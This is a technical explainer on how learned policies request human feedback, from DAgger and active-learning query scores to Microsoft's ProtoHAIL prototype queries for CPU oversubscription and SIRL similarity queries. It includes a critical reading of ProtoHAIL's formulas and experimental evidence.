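# Active human feedback on a learned policy: asking experts about representations and risky actions

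## What does it mean for a policy to ask for feedback?

Active human feedback is a way of training and running a machine-learning system in which the system chooses when a person should help it. The system's policy is the learned rule that maps what it observes to the action it takes. A policy might turn a camera image into a steering angle, or the load on a group of servers into a decision to start one more. The overseer is the person who answers the system's questions (researchers also write expert, supervisor, annotator or mentor). A query is one question that the system puts to the overseer, which includes asking the overseer to take over the controls.

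A policy turns each observation into a representation, an internal encoding of the situation, and bases its action on that. A camera delivers hundreds of thousands of numbers per frame, most of them irrelevant to the task. The encoding reduces them to a much shorter list, and situations with similar lists tend to get similar actions. The policy cannot use anything the encoding leaves out. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, that an image can show an object's shape and still leave its mass and friction uncertain.

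Engineers have two main ways to train a policy. In imitation learning, an expert performs the task while each observation is recorded with the action the expert took, and training adjusts the policy until it reproduces those actions. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, treats each recorded step as a separate prediction problem. In reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward instead of the right actions. The system tries actions, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward, E[Σ γᵗrₜ], where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The choice depends largely on what people can provide. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, point out that demonstrating a grasp to a robot is simple, while designing a reward that produces one can be hard.

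### Why a copied policy drifts

A recording of an expert contains only the situations that the expert got into. When a cloned policy makes a small mistake, it can reach a situation where it has no example to follow and make a larger mistake. This is called compounding error. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic bound. If the policy picks a wrong action with probability ε in the states the expert visits, and the task lasts T steps, the policy can make up to T²ε more mistakes than the expert on average. The bound grows with the square of T because the first mistake can happen at any of T steps, with probability of about ε at each, and the policy may then go wrong at every remaining step, of which there are up to T. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a task of 100 steps, the bound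 allows an average of 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if mistakes did not lead to more mistakes.

More recordings of the same kind may not help. Ross and colleagues used a human player's laps to train a policy to steer a kart in a racing game, on a track that floats in space. Training on more laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were all much alike and none showed how to get back from the edge. In Super Mario Bros., a policy trained by imitation often got stuck against obstacles, because the demonstrator had always jumped well before reaching one and so the data contained no examples of getting unstuck.

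Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects answers in the places where the policy actually ends up:

1. Train a first policy on the expert's recordings.
2. Let that policy run, and have the expert label every state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken there.
3. Add these labels to all the earlier ones, retrain on the whole set, and go back to step 2.

In early rounds the expert may also take some of the decisions, so that a poor policy does not fill the dataset with states that later policies never reach. In the kart game, the policy stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds. The bound also improves to roughly uTε, where ε is now the error rate on the states the policies themselves reach, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps,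 u is a small constant and the total cost grows in proportion to the length of the task. If one wrong action can cause failure for the rest of the task, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than for plain copying.

Later work suggests that the benefit of asking depends on the setting. Foster and colleagues showed that part of the quadratic growth came from the way people trained and analysed cloned policies. They used the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy more when it gives the expert's action less probability. With this loss, cloning alone achieves linear growth if the expert is deterministic and one policy serves for every step, and online querying cannot improve on this without further assumptions about the class of policies. If the expert's actions vary at random, quadratic growth returns in the worst case. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot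 and an Atari game, the gap to the expert did not widen as the task got longer.

Continuous actions, such as steering angles or joint torques, can be much worse. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that the error of a smooth, deterministic copied policy can grow exponentially with task length, even in a system where disturbances die away by themselves. A policy can avoid this by committing to several actions at a time (action chunking) or by generating its actions by gradually removing noise from a random start (a diffusion policy). If the system itself may be unstable, no method that learns from recordings alone is safe in general, although recordings that spread widely enough around the expert's usual path can still suffice. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in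 Behavior Cloning* (2025) makes the same distinction between discrete and continuous actions in its review of earlier work.

These theorems describe the worst case, and Foster and colleagues' simulated walker, which also has continuous actions, did fine without asking for feedback. The argument for using an overseer is probably strongest for physical systems that tip over or spin out when left alone, provided someone can correct them in time.

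DAgger needs many labels. One kart lap produced about 1,000, so 20 rounds came to about 20,000 for one track. The Mario experiment used 5,000 per round, or 100,000 in all, which was practical because the "expert" was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. In *Active Imitation Learning*, Judah, Fern and colleagues (2014) judged that such algorithms query the expert "quite aggressively", enough to make them impractical with human experts. They aimed to learn a policy nearly as good as the expert's from as few queries as possible.

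### Choosing the question

The general theory of choosing which questions to ask is called active learning. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, states its central hypothesis that an algorithm will do better with less training if it chooses the data it learns from. One of the survey's toy examples has 400 points in two overlapping clouds. A classifier trained on the labels of 30 randomly chosen points reaches 0.7 accuracy, and one trained on the labels of 30 points near its own dividing line reaches 0.9.

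To choose, the system needs an acquisition function, a score by which it ranks possible queries. Three are common.

- **Entropy** measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the possible answers: −Σ P(y|x) log P(y|x), where x is the case and y runs over the answers. The system asks where this is highest.
- **Ensemble disagreement** takes several models trained on the same data and sends the overseer the case on which their predictions differ most.
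- **Expected information gain** is the amount by which an answer should shrink the system's uncertainty about its own parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, found a convenient way to compute the last of these: subtract the average entropy of the individual models' predictions from the entropy of their averaged prediction. Suppose a robot must turn left or right. If every model gives each direction a 50% chance, both entropies are 1 bit and the gain is zero. If half the models are 99% sure of left and the other half 99% sure of right, the averaged prediction is still 50–50, but each model's own prediction has an entropy of only about 0.08 bits, so the gain is 0.92 bits. The entropy of the averaged prediction is 1 bit in both cases, and Houlsby and colleagues describe how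 selecting by that entropy alone can lead back repeatedly to noisy cases where answers teach little. *BatchBALD* (2019) explains that a high gain marks a case whose true label would also reveal something about the true parameters.

Whether a query is useful depends on which of two kinds of uncertainty prompted it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare the toss of a coin with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who knows no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but a dictionary settles only the second. A query can reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, but asking about aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from inherent randomness, wastes the overseer's time.

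The boundary between chance and missing knowledge depends on which features the system encodes. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example in which two classes overlap, apparently at random, until adding a second feature separates them completely. Apparent randomness may therefore come from a feature missing from the policy's representation.

None of these scores is fully reliable. In one of Hüllermeier and Waegeman's examples, an image classifier wrongly labelled a picture "stone wall" with 87.63% certainty. Settles adds that the most uncertain case may be unlike anything else the system will encounter, so its label won't help with other cases. One fix is to multiply the score by the case's average similarity to all the others.

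Action risk is the estimated chance or size of harm or failure if the system carries out the proposed action, and it is separate from uncertainty. A robot may be unsure which of two empty shelves to use when either choice is harmless. It may also be confident in its route along the top of a staircase, where one slip could cause serious harm. If it asked for help based only on uncertainty, it would ask about the shelves and not the stairs, which is why some robot methods estimate risk directly. High risk alone doesn't make a question useful either, because the expert's answer must come while it can still change the outcome. Judah and colleagues give the example of a bicycle that has already begun an unavoidable fall, when no action can prevent the crash.

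### Two things to ask about

Whatever the score, the system selects a query and puts it to the overseer, whose answer changes the policy. The updated policy then selects the next query, and the process repeats. Methods differ in what the queries are about.

A delivery robot's representation might group drinking glasses with plastic cups because the two look alike to its camera. The robot could ask about the representation by showing the overseer several members of the group and asking whether they belong together. If the overseer says no, that answer is relevant to every glass the robot will handle. The robot could also ask about a single action, checking whether to go ahead when its gripper is about to lift a glass with the force that suits plastic. A refusal protects that glass but doesn't explain what was wrong, so after a few refusals the robot might as easily learn to avoid the shelf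 where the glasses are kept as to handle glass carefully.

Another reason to check the grouping is that questions about actions can fail to reveal the fault. The robot has lifted a thousand plastic cups without trouble, and its encoding does not distinguish this glass from them. Its confidence is therefore high, and the members of an ensemble built on the same encoding would agree, so the robot may never ask about the lift for which it most needs feedback.

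An overseer who has checked a policy's representation still needs to check its actions. A robot that tells glass from plastic perfectly can still face a risky action, such as picking up a wet glass at the edge of a table. ProtoHAIL therefore asks its overseer about both the representation and the actions.

The two kinds also differ in timing. Settles distinguishes stream-based from pool-based selection. In stream-based selection, cases arrive one by one and the system must decide immediately whether to ask about each. In pool-based selection, it ranks a whole collection of cases and picks the best ones to ask about. A question about a lift in progress is stream-based, while a question about a grouping can usually wait, so the system can save up several for one sitting.

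Lopes and Montesano (2014) observe in *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* that people's answers are biased and inconsistent, whereas classical active learning assumed an unbiased and consistent source. They also note that people sometimes find it easier to give information other than labels, which is a reason to ask about more than the next action.

### Who starts the exchange

In one arrangement, the person decides when to give feedback. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) describes HG-DAgger, a human-gated variant of DAgger in which the expert corrects the system whenever it enters an unsafe state and hands back control once it is safe again. Each period of expert control is called an intervention. A person can notice dangers that the system has no way to measure. But the person has to watch the whole time, even when nothing is going wrong, and can hardly do that for a dozen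 robots.

The system can also request feedback after a run is over. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) lets the policy finish each episode, then selects the states far from its existing data and sends them to the expert in a batch. The expert doesn't have to be present during the run, so no one can stop a bad action. This makes the method better suited to a simulator, or a task where failures do little harm, than to a robot carrying glass.

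A system that asks before it acts must know when to ask. Confidence-Based Autonomy, a 2009 method that Judah and colleagues tested, pauses the policy when its uncertainty rises above a threshold, takes the action the expert suggests, updates the policy and resumes. The overseer can do other work between requests. Judah and colleagues found the automatic procedure for setting the threshold unreliable because it was quite sensitive to the learner's initial training data. Gao and colleagues note that ThriftyDAgger, a later robot method that requests help in novel or risky states, works only as well as its estimates of novelty and risk. When those estimates are too low, the system doesn't request help, and the overseer, who has stopped watching because the system was supposed to ask, has no reason to check.

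## How does one system ask about both its representation and its actions?

In *Risk-aware Adaptive Virtual CPU Oversubscription in Microsoft Cloud*, Wang, Das and colleagues (2024) developed Prototypical Human-in-the-loop Imitation Learning (ProtoHAIL) for the cloud that hosts Microsoft's own services. ProtoHAIL queries an overseer about the groups into which it sorts situations and about the actions it proposes. It does this during training, so nobody has to stand by to answer queries while the policy runs.

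### Why a smaller allocation is riskier

A cloud provider runs several virtual machines on each physical server, or node. A customer requests a machine with a certain number of virtual cores, each a share of the node's processor, and often requests more than the machine will use. *ProtoRAIL* (Wang, Das and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, gives the example of a node with 60 physical cores and customers who request machines with 16 virtual cores. Each virtual core takes up 1.2 physical cores, so three machines need 57.6 and the node is full. But 99% of the time the three machines use no more than 6, 12 and 8 virtual cores, or about 32 physical cores in total. The other 28 sit idle, along with any memory that a fourth machine could have used. *Coach* (2025), a study of Microsoft's Azure cloud, found that cloud platforms remain underused despite several proposed fixes, and that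 processors are the main underused resource.

Providers respond with oversubscription, which means reserving less than each customer requested and placing more machines on the node, assuming the machines won't all be busy at once. The action ProtoHAIL's policy chooses is the share of the request to allocate, a number between 0 and 1. At 1, each machine in the example gets its 16 cores and three fit on the node, while at 0.5 each gets 8 cores and six fit.

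A lower number is therefore riskier. A machine may exceed its allocation when it needs to, and if several do so together, the node overloads and its services slow down. Wang and colleagues call a node hot when its processor use goes above 85%. They measure risk by the share of hot nodes and benefit by the number of cores left for more machines.

Microsoft's production rule identified clients with low expected use and applied one constant rate to all their machines throughout the machines' lifetimes. But use varies by hour and by service. Email is busy on weekdays, games are busy in people's spare time, and monitoring software runs on a schedule set by its team. A policy that recognises these patterns could cut allocations when a service is quiet and restore them before it gets busy.

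Wang and colleagues train the policy by imitation learning, with a log of recorded processor use as the expert. The log can fill this role because, in hindsight, the best allocation for a machine is roughly what it went on to use. They use the peak within each hour as a conservative target. The overseer's separate role is to answer questions while the policy learns.

### From usage records to prototypes

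An encoder turns each machine's history (its requests, use and earlier allocations) into a short vector, h. The encoder can be any neural network that handles sequences. Each prototype is a vector of the same length that represents a group of similar histories.

The design builds on ProSeNet, a network that classifies sequences by comparing them with a few stored examples, called prototypes. *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes* (Ming and Qu, 2019) applied it to vehicle faults, heart recordings, proteins and customer reviews. ProSeNet rated one review as negative because its similarity score was 0.69 with a stored complaint about good food with bad service, and 0.30 with one about slow service. A person can read that explanation because the stored examples are real. Every four passes through the training data, ProSeNet moves each prototype onto the encoding of the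 nearest real sequence. Experts can also edit the prototypes and retrain the network with those changes. In a test with online workers, such edits made the prototypes easier to interpret without reducing performance.

ProtoHAIL trains its prototypes with three losses. In the formulas below, pₖ is a prototype, f is the encoder and τ is a history.

- **Representative:** the average of ‖pₖ − f(τ)‖² over the histories in each group. Lowering it draws a prototype and its members together.
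- **Diverse:** minus the average of ‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖² over all pairs of prototypes. Lowering it pushes prototypes apart, so that they don't duplicate one another. The corresponding penalty in ProSeNet falls to zero once two prototypes are a set distance apart. ProtoHAIL's has no such limit, and only the other losses hold the prototypes back.
- **Interpretable:** the average of ‖pₖ − f(τᴱ)‖², where τᴱ is the recorded history nearest to the prototype. Lowering it keeps each prototype close to a real case that a person can inspect.

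A fourth loss, for imitation, penalises differences between the policy's action and the recorded one. Wang and colleagues describe two versions and use behaviour cloning in their experiments. They chose the weights by trying many combinations:

L = 0.8·L_rep + 0.1·L_div + 0.1·L_int + 1.0·L_imitation

The policy then computes its action from the distances between the current history and the prototypes:

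a = σ(−b₁‖h − p₁‖² − … − b_K‖h − p_K‖²)

Here K is the number of prototypes, the b's are learned weights, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

Multiplying out the squares shows that, unless the weights sum to zero, the action depends only on the distance from h to a single point, the weighted average of all the prototypes. This differs from Wang and colleagues' description of the formula as predicting an action by reference to the nearest prototype. Suppose encodings are single numbers, two prototypes sit at 0 and 4, and both weights are 0.1. A history at 1 is closer to the first prototype, with squared distances of 1 and 9. A history at 3 is closer to the second, with squared distances of 9 and 1. In both cases the value inside the sigmoid is −1, so both machines get an allocation of 0.27 although they belong to different groups.

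In ProtoHAIL, the more distant prototype contributes the larger term. ProSeNet avoids this by using exp(−d²) as its similarity score, where d is the distance. The score is 0.37 at a distance of 1 and about 0.0001 at a distance of 3, so distant prototypes hardly count. ProtoHAIL's policy can still be accurate, because training shapes the encoder and the weights together. But an overseer who approves every prototype has checked how the encoder groups histories and learned little about how the policy turns a group into an allocation. ProtoRAIL is closer to the verbal description because each prototype has its own policy, and the final action is an average of the policies' outputs, weighted by similarity.

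### Which prototypes and actions it asks about

ProtoHAIL asks about a prototype only if the entropy of its distances to its members reaches a threshold and its average distance to them is among the N largest. The aim is to find groups that their stored example represents poorly, perhaps because they mix two patterns of use.

Wang and colleagues don't specify how they turn distances into the probabilities needed to compute entropy, and different methods can give opposite results. Suppose every member of a group is equally far from the prototype. If the system sorts distances into bins, they all fall into one bin and the entropy is zero. If it instead divides each distance by their sum, every member gets the same probability and the entropy is as high as possible.

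The distance test also excluded very little. In the cloud experiment, training began with six prototypes and N was 5, so the test excluded only the tightest group, and after one merge it excluded nothing. The entropy threshold must therefore have determined nearly all of the selection. With N below 3, no prototype passed both tests, which suggests that the two measures tended to select different groups.

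The system asks about an action only if the policy is uncertain about it, again measured by entropy, and the action is lower than the recorded one. Suppose the log shows that a machine went on to use 12 of its 16 cores, a rate of 0.75. A proposal of 0.5 would leave it four cores short, so the system would ask about it if the policy was uncertain. It wouldn't ask about a confident proposal, however large the shortfall. It also wouldn't ask about a proposal of 0.9, which would waste capacity without adding risk.

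The risk condition compares each proposed allocation with what the machine went on to use. This works while the policy trains on old logs, but in live operation the next hour's use is still unknown, so the condition can't flag a dangerous allocation in advance. Even in training, it is a little odd to ask a person about an action when the log already contains the target. The overseer can still help by judging whether the log is reliable, for example when a one-off fault caused a high reading.

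Wang and colleagues give conflicting values for two settings. They list the uncertainty threshold as 0.8 in their configuration but as 0.55 for the reported results, and they found that values between 0.5 and 0.75 worked well, which would exclude 0.8. They give the default interval between queries as 10 training iterations and, in the next sentence, as 100. An interval of 10 fits the rest of their account better, because they report an average of six queries over about 300 iterations of training, and an interval of 100 would allow only three or four.

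### What the overseer can answer

The overseer can vote a prototype, an action, or a pair of prototypes up or down. The overseer can also change the set of prototypes directly by merging two or splitting one. Merging replaces the two prototypes with the average of their vectors. Splitting creates a new prototype at the encoding of the group's most distant member. After either change, the system runs 30 extra training iterations to let the new arrangement settle before the next query.

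Wang and colleagues reproduce two exchanges from the cloud experiment. By that stage, three of the six prototypes had problems. The policy was allocating far more to most services in group 1 than they used. It was allocating less to services in group 5 than they used, which risked overloading. Group 4 had almost no members.

At step 110, the system flagged prototypes 5 and 1 because they looked unstable, with scores of 0.99 and 1.08. It prompted the overseer to rate each one as good or bad, abstain, or split one of them. The overseer rated prototype 1 bad. At step 240, the system listed three pairs that looked redundant (4 and 1, 2 and 0, 2 and 5) and gave the overseer the option to merge any of them. The overseer merged 4 and 1. Three prototypes remained at the end of training. One covered email and other work services, another covered services that don't deal with users directly, and the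 third covered social media and games.

In these exchanges, the overseer acted on the group that was wasting capacity and on the nearly empty one, but not on group 5, which had the overload risk. The prompts show only prototype numbers and scores. An overseer would need to look at the usage curves behind them to tell wasted capacity from overload risk, and Wang and colleagues don't describe what else was on the screen. They say that questions about risky actions take a similar form, but give no example.

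### How a vote changes the training

Each vote counts as +1 or −1. ProtoHAIL sums the votes that a prototype, pair or action has received and scales the total to a number G between −1 and 1. It then multiplies the relevant loss by a gate, Φ = exp(−G):

L′ = 0.8·L_rep·Φ(pₖ) + 0.1·L_div·Φ(pᵢ, pⱼ) + 0.1·L_int·Φ(pₖ) + 1.0·L_imitation·Φ(a)

Without votes, G is 0 and the gate is 1, so the loss is unchanged. A full downvote sets G to −1 and multiplies the loss by about 2.72, while a full upvote multiplies it by about 0.37. The loss on a fully rejected item is therefore weighted about 7.4 times as heavily as the loss on a fully approved one.

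A vote changes how much weight existing data gets but doesn't supply a correct action. If the policy proposes 0.5 for a machine that used 0.75 and the overseer votes it down, the vote pulls the policy more strongly towards 0.75. The overseer can't specify that 0.9 would be safer because the service is about to grow. An upvote is more useful when the log is wrong, because it weakens the pull towards a reading the overseer distrusts.

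Downvoting a prototype can make the representation worse if its group mixes different kinds of member, such as email servers and game servers. The representative loss is lowest when the prototype sits at the average of its members, so a downvote pulls it harder towards a midpoint that represents neither kind well. The same loss trains the encoder, which learns to place the two kinds closer together. The overseer should split such a group instead. A downvote is only safe if the prototype has drifted away from a group that does belong together. Downvoting a pair of prototypes is simpler. The diversity loss is negative, so a downvote makes it more negative and pushes the two prototypes further apart.

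Wang and colleagues adapted the gate from *Human-Guided Learning of Column Networks* (Das, Yu and colleagues, 2019), in which the expert did name the right answer. That paper studied networks that classify linked items, such as medical articles that cite one another. Experts wrote if–then rules, for example that if an article cites another containing the words "fat" and "obese", it is probably about type 2 diabetes. Where a rule applied, signals inside the network were multiplied by a gate of exp(α(1 − P)), where P is the probability that the network currently gave to the expert's preferred label and α is the weight of the advice. At P = 0.2 and α = 1 the gate is about 2.2, and it shrinks towards 1 as the network gives that label a higher probability. ProtoHAIL's gate instead depends on accumulated votes, so an old downvote still has an effect after training has fixed the problem, until new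 upvotes cancel it.

Das and colleagues also tested bad advice by replacing the preferred labels in their rules with wrong ones. The network lost little accuracy with α at 0.2 or 0.4, because correct data made up for the bad advice, but its accuracy fell at higher values. Wang and colleagues report no comparable test with mistaken votes. Robustness to mistakes matters more for ProtoHAIL, since a few answers from one person may determine which prototypes are kept.

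An expert who is asked about a group of states can also answer with actions. In *Active Advice Seeking for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Odom and Natarajan (2016) grouped similar states and asked the expert about the most uncertain group. The expert replied with actions to prefer and actions to avoid. For yellow traffic lights in general, a driver might prefer braking, avoid accelerating and give no preference about steering. In the paper's illustration, a learner has copied mistaken moves in three neighbouring squares of a grid, and one answer (go right, and not up, down or left) corrects all three. The method relies on the states in a group calling for similar actions. With larger groups, each answer covers more states, but those states are less likely to call for similar actions.

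### What the experiments found

Wang and colleagues collected two weeks of data from 30 randomly chosen services on Microsoft's internal cloud. They tested each policy in a simplified simulator that places virtual machines on nodes after the policy has set their allocations. They ran five random seeds and compared ProtoHAIL with fixed rules, reinforcement learning and other imitation learning methods, including DAgger with 20 steps of expert guidance.

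They also tried the method on airline overbooking, where selling too many tickets means compensating passengers who can't board. They used the US Department of Transportation's quarterly counts of boarded and bumped passengers for 32 airlines from 1998 to 2021. The data doesn't include overbooking rates or true demand, so the researchers generated both and trained a simulator on the result.

| Method | Hot nodes | Spare cores | Airline cost (millions) | Airline profit (millions) |
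|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single fixed rate | 0% | 7,450 | 0 | 0 |
| Moving average of past use | 1.39% | 7,628 | 0.96 | 6.79 |
| Reinforcement learning (DDPG) | 1.47% | 5,030 | 12.37 | 2.35 |
| Adversarial imitation (GAIL) | 1.2% | 6,980 | 2.74 | 4.56 |
| Behaviour cloning | 1.19% | 7,870 | 1.47 | 7.21 |
| DAgger, 20 expert steps | 0.96% | 7,938 | 0.47 | 6.95 |
| ProtoHAIL without feedback | 0% | 8,153 | 0.31 | 8.79 |
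| ProtoHAIL with feedback | 0% | 8,161 | 0.14 | 13.65 |

ProtoHAIL did best overall on both tasks. In the cloud task, the safest simple rule, a single fixed rate, also produced no hot nodes, but ProtoHAIL left 711 more spare cores, or about 9.5% more.

Very little of that improvement came from the overseer's feedback. Without feedback, ProtoHAIL had 283 more spare cores than plain behaviour cloning, and feedback added 8 more, or 0.1%. ProtoHAIL already had no hot nodes without feedback, so feedback couldn't reduce the measured risk further. Prototypes seem to have helped here whether or not a person checked them.

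The difference of eight cores may not be real, because Wang and colleagues report single figures without any measure of spread between seeds. They do report p-values below 0.05 throughout from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares paired results. But if the pairs are the five seeds, even a method that wins on all five gets an exact two-sided p-value of 2/32, or 0.0625. To get below 0.05, they must have used a one-sided test, an approximation or more than five pairs.

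The number of prototypes made a larger difference than the feedback did. Wang and colleagues tried every number from 2 to 6 and got between 8,067 spare cores (with two prototypes) and 8,161 (with three), a range of 94. With six they got 8,150 and a few hot nodes. In the cloud experiment, the overseer's work included reducing six prototypes to three. Trying all five settings led to the same number, and an engineer could do that without human feedback.

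Feedback did far more in the airline task. It cut compensation by 55%, from 0.31 to 0.14 million, and raised profit by 55%, from 8.79 to 13.65 million. About three quarters of ProtoHAIL's profit gain over behaviour cloning came with the feedback. The number of prototypes chosen can't explain this, since every number from 2 to 6 gave a profit of at least 12.59 million. This is the best evidence that ProtoHAIL's questions help, though the task's data are partly invented. The definition of the action is also puzzling, because Wang and colleagues multiply an action between 0 and 1 by the number of seats to get the number of tickets sold, so an airline could never overbook. In ProtoRAIL, the same group treats the ratio as seats per ticket sold, which makes more sense and still means that lower values are riskier.

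The system asked an average of 6 queries in the cloud task and 8 in the airline task, against DAgger's 20 expert steps. The saving in human effort is hard to judge from these counts, because the expert gives one action per DAgger step, while a ProtoHAIL query can list three pairs of prototypes and require the overseer to study the usage of dozens of machines. Wang and colleagues don't report how long the answers took, how many people answered, what those people knew about the services, or whether the same person answered for all five seeds.

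Wang and colleagues argue that feedback on prototypes carries much richer information than feedback on actions. This may be right, since merging two prototypes affects every history in both groups. But they compared all the feedback with none and didn't test prototype questions or action questions alone, so their results can't show which kind helped or whether a system needs both.

Real nodes seldom overheat together, so a pressure test lowered the level of use at which a node counted as hot to far below its realistic value. ProtoHAIL still did best, with 86.25% hot nodes and 34 spare cores, compared with 90.74% and 23 for DAgger and 92.61% and 28 for behaviour cloning. But with more than four in five nodes counted as overloaded, none of the three policies was coping. The test didn't include ProtoHAIL without feedback, so it doesn't show whether the overseer's answers made the policy more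 robust.

The evidence for ProtoHAIL is thin, and the method has no theoretical guarantee. Wang and colleagues describe proving a regret bound as an open problem that prototypes make harder. Such a bound would limit how much worse the policy can perform in total than the best available policy. DAgger has a bound of this general kind.

### Later work by the same group

The group has also tried to control risk without asking anyone. In *COIN*, Wang, Das and colleagues (2024) trained an imitation policy for the same problem under a chance constraint, which limits the probability of congestion, and used an ensemble of models to estimate the value of the policy's decisions. They report a three- to fourfold improvement in efficiency and safety in many scenarios. Such a constraint applies to every allocation during training, including the confident ones that ProtoHAIL's query rule skips.

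ProtoRAIL, presented in May 2025, kept the questions and moved the method closer to real use. Wang and colleagues replayed two weeks of processor use from 300 clusters in two regions and deployed the system for some of Microsoft's internal clients. They report that it saved 20.5% of core hours, compared with 5.2% for the existing rule, and set allocations too low 0.2% of the time instead of 7%. Pilot studies for the remaining internal machines were under way. In their abstract, they give a reduction in risk of 90-fold or more and a saving of about 7 to 10% in otherwise stranded resources. These figures compare the whole system with what came before, so they don't isolate the effect of the questions, but the researchers do report that adding feedback lowered risk and often increased savings.

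The number of queries stayed at about six, but the overseer could now be a large language model. The group found that language models were as good as people at judging whether usage patterns belonged together, but people were better at the finer questions of risk. If this result holds up, an operator could leave most of the merging and splitting to a model and save the engineers' time for risky actions. ProtoHAIL's query rule would first need a way to recognise risky actions without looking up the answer in the log.

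## How can a person check and correct a learned representation?

A representation is a list of numbers, and nobody can tell by reading it whether a robot distinguishes glass from plastic. A system therefore has to turn questions about its representation into ones a person can answer. ProtoHAIL has people vote on prototypes. Other systems have a person judge which of several behaviours are alike, give the value of a named feature in a scene, or answer a verbal question about how a feature should affect the task.

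### What counts as a good representation

Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, propose a mathematical definition. A person and a robot observe the same situation, one through eyes and ears and the other through sensors. The person attends to a few features, φ_H, such as how far a cup is from a laptop. The robot has its own encoding, φ_R. The two are aligned to the extent that a simple calculation can recover the person's features from the robot's encoding:

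alignment = −min_F Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R − φ_H‖² − λ·dim(φ_R)

F is a table of weights that turns the robot's numbers into estimates of the person's features. The first term adds up the squared errors in those estimates over all situations. The second term penalises long encodings, which have more room for irrelevant detail, and λ sets the size of that penalty.

Suppose the person cares about the distance from cup to laptop in centimetres. If the robot's encoding contains that distance in inches, multiplying by 2.54 recovers it exactly. If the encoding leaves out the laptop's position, no choice of F can recover the distance. An encoding that lists the raw positions of both objects contains all the information but still scores badly, because no weighted sum of positions gives the distance. For example, it would have to give 10 cm for a cup 10 cm to the left or right of the laptop, but zero for a cup on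 top of it.

A neural network could learn to compute the distance from the positions, but it would need many labelled examples. Bobu and colleagues restrict F to weighted sums so that the person's features can be recovered with little human effort. They reviewed more than 100 papers and concluded that more structured representations align better but always require more work from people. In one comparison they cite, features that people had taught one at a time produced a third of the alignment error that raw observations did. This advantage disappeared when the learned features were noisy.

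Nobody can compute this score directly for a real person, because φ_H is in the person's head. The queries below provide evidence about it.

### Asking which behaviours are alike

People can't always list the features they use, so in *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked them to compare behaviours instead. The system shows three trajectories (complete movements, here of a robot arm carrying a cup), and the person picks the two most alike. Two movements can follow very different paths and still count as alike because both stay close to the table and away from the laptop.

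An encoder turns each trajectory into a short vector, and d is the squared distance between two such vectors. If the person picks P₁ and P₂ and leaves out N, the loss is:

L = max(d(P₁, P₂) − d(P₁, N) + α, 0) + max(d(P₂, P₁) − d(P₂, N) + α, 0)

This is a triplet loss. It is zero when each trajectory in the chosen pair is closer to its partner than to the one left out, by a margin of at least α in squared distance. Suppose the vectors are single numbers, with P₁ at 0, P₂ at 2 and N at 3, and the margin is 1. The squared distance is 4 between P₁ and P₂, 9 between P₁ and N, and 1 between P₂ and N. The first term is max(4 − 9 + 1, 0) = 0, and the second is max(4 − 1 + 1, 0) = 4. The loss is positive because P₂ is closer to N than to P₁. If training moves P₂ to 1, its squared distance becomes 1 from P₁ and 4 from N, and both terms are zero.

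A person's answers about whether two movements are alike don't depend on what they want the robot to do. Someone who wants the cup far from the laptop and someone who wants it close can agree that two movements are alike. One encoder can therefore serve both people, and the robot then learns each person's preferences separately by showing them pairs of movements and asking which is better.

Bobu and colleagues first tested the method with a simulated person whose answers depended on four known features. In GridRobot, a robot crosses a 5-by-5 grid with two obstacles and a laptop, and 19 numbers describe each trajectory. In JacoRobot, a seven-jointed arm moves over a table near a laptop and a person, and 2,037 numbers describe each trajectory. The four features in JacoRobot were the arm's height above the table, whether it held a cup upright, and its distances from the laptop and the person.

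With 1,000 similarity queries, SIRL's encoder predicted the four features best in both environments and was the most useful for learning new preferences. The alternatives were an encoder trained without feedback to compress and reconstruct trajectories, encoders trained on preference answers, and an encoder with random weights. The random encoder often beat those trained on preferences. Training on a few people's preferences can apparently bias a representation so much that a later learner would do better to start from random weights, which is a good reason to ask about the representation separately.

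The method needs many answers because each one picks one of three pairs and so carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits. After 100 queries in JacoRobot, an encoder trained only on those answers supported new preferences no better than the random encoder did.

Similarity queries improved preference predictions much less with real people than in simulation. Ten participants each answered 100 queries about a version of JacoRobot with only two features, height above the table and distance from the laptop. The encoder trained on all 1,000 answers was twice as good as a random encoder at predicting the features. Training on similarity answers also improved predictions of each participant's preferences (p = 0.025), even when the researchers held that participant's answers out of training (p = 0.043).

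Bobu and colleagues give several reasons. Participants watched three-dimensional movements on a flat screen, and some judged them differently from different viewpoints. Some found it hard to choose when two movements had the same height but different distances from the laptop. The researchers had also told participants which two features mattered, and so partly supplied the representation they were trying to measure.

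SIRL shows people randomly chosen triplets, and Bobu and colleagues leave choosing more informative ones to future work. The trained encoding is also a vector that nobody can interpret, so an overseer who suspects a fault can only answer more queries and hope the answers correct it.

### Labelling features inside a policy

A concept bottleneck makes part of the policy readable. The policy has two layers, π(s) = f(g(s)). The concept layer g predicts the values of named features from the observation s, and the action layer f chooses an action from those values alone. A person can read the predicted values, see that g has predicted "door open" when the door is closed, and correct the value.

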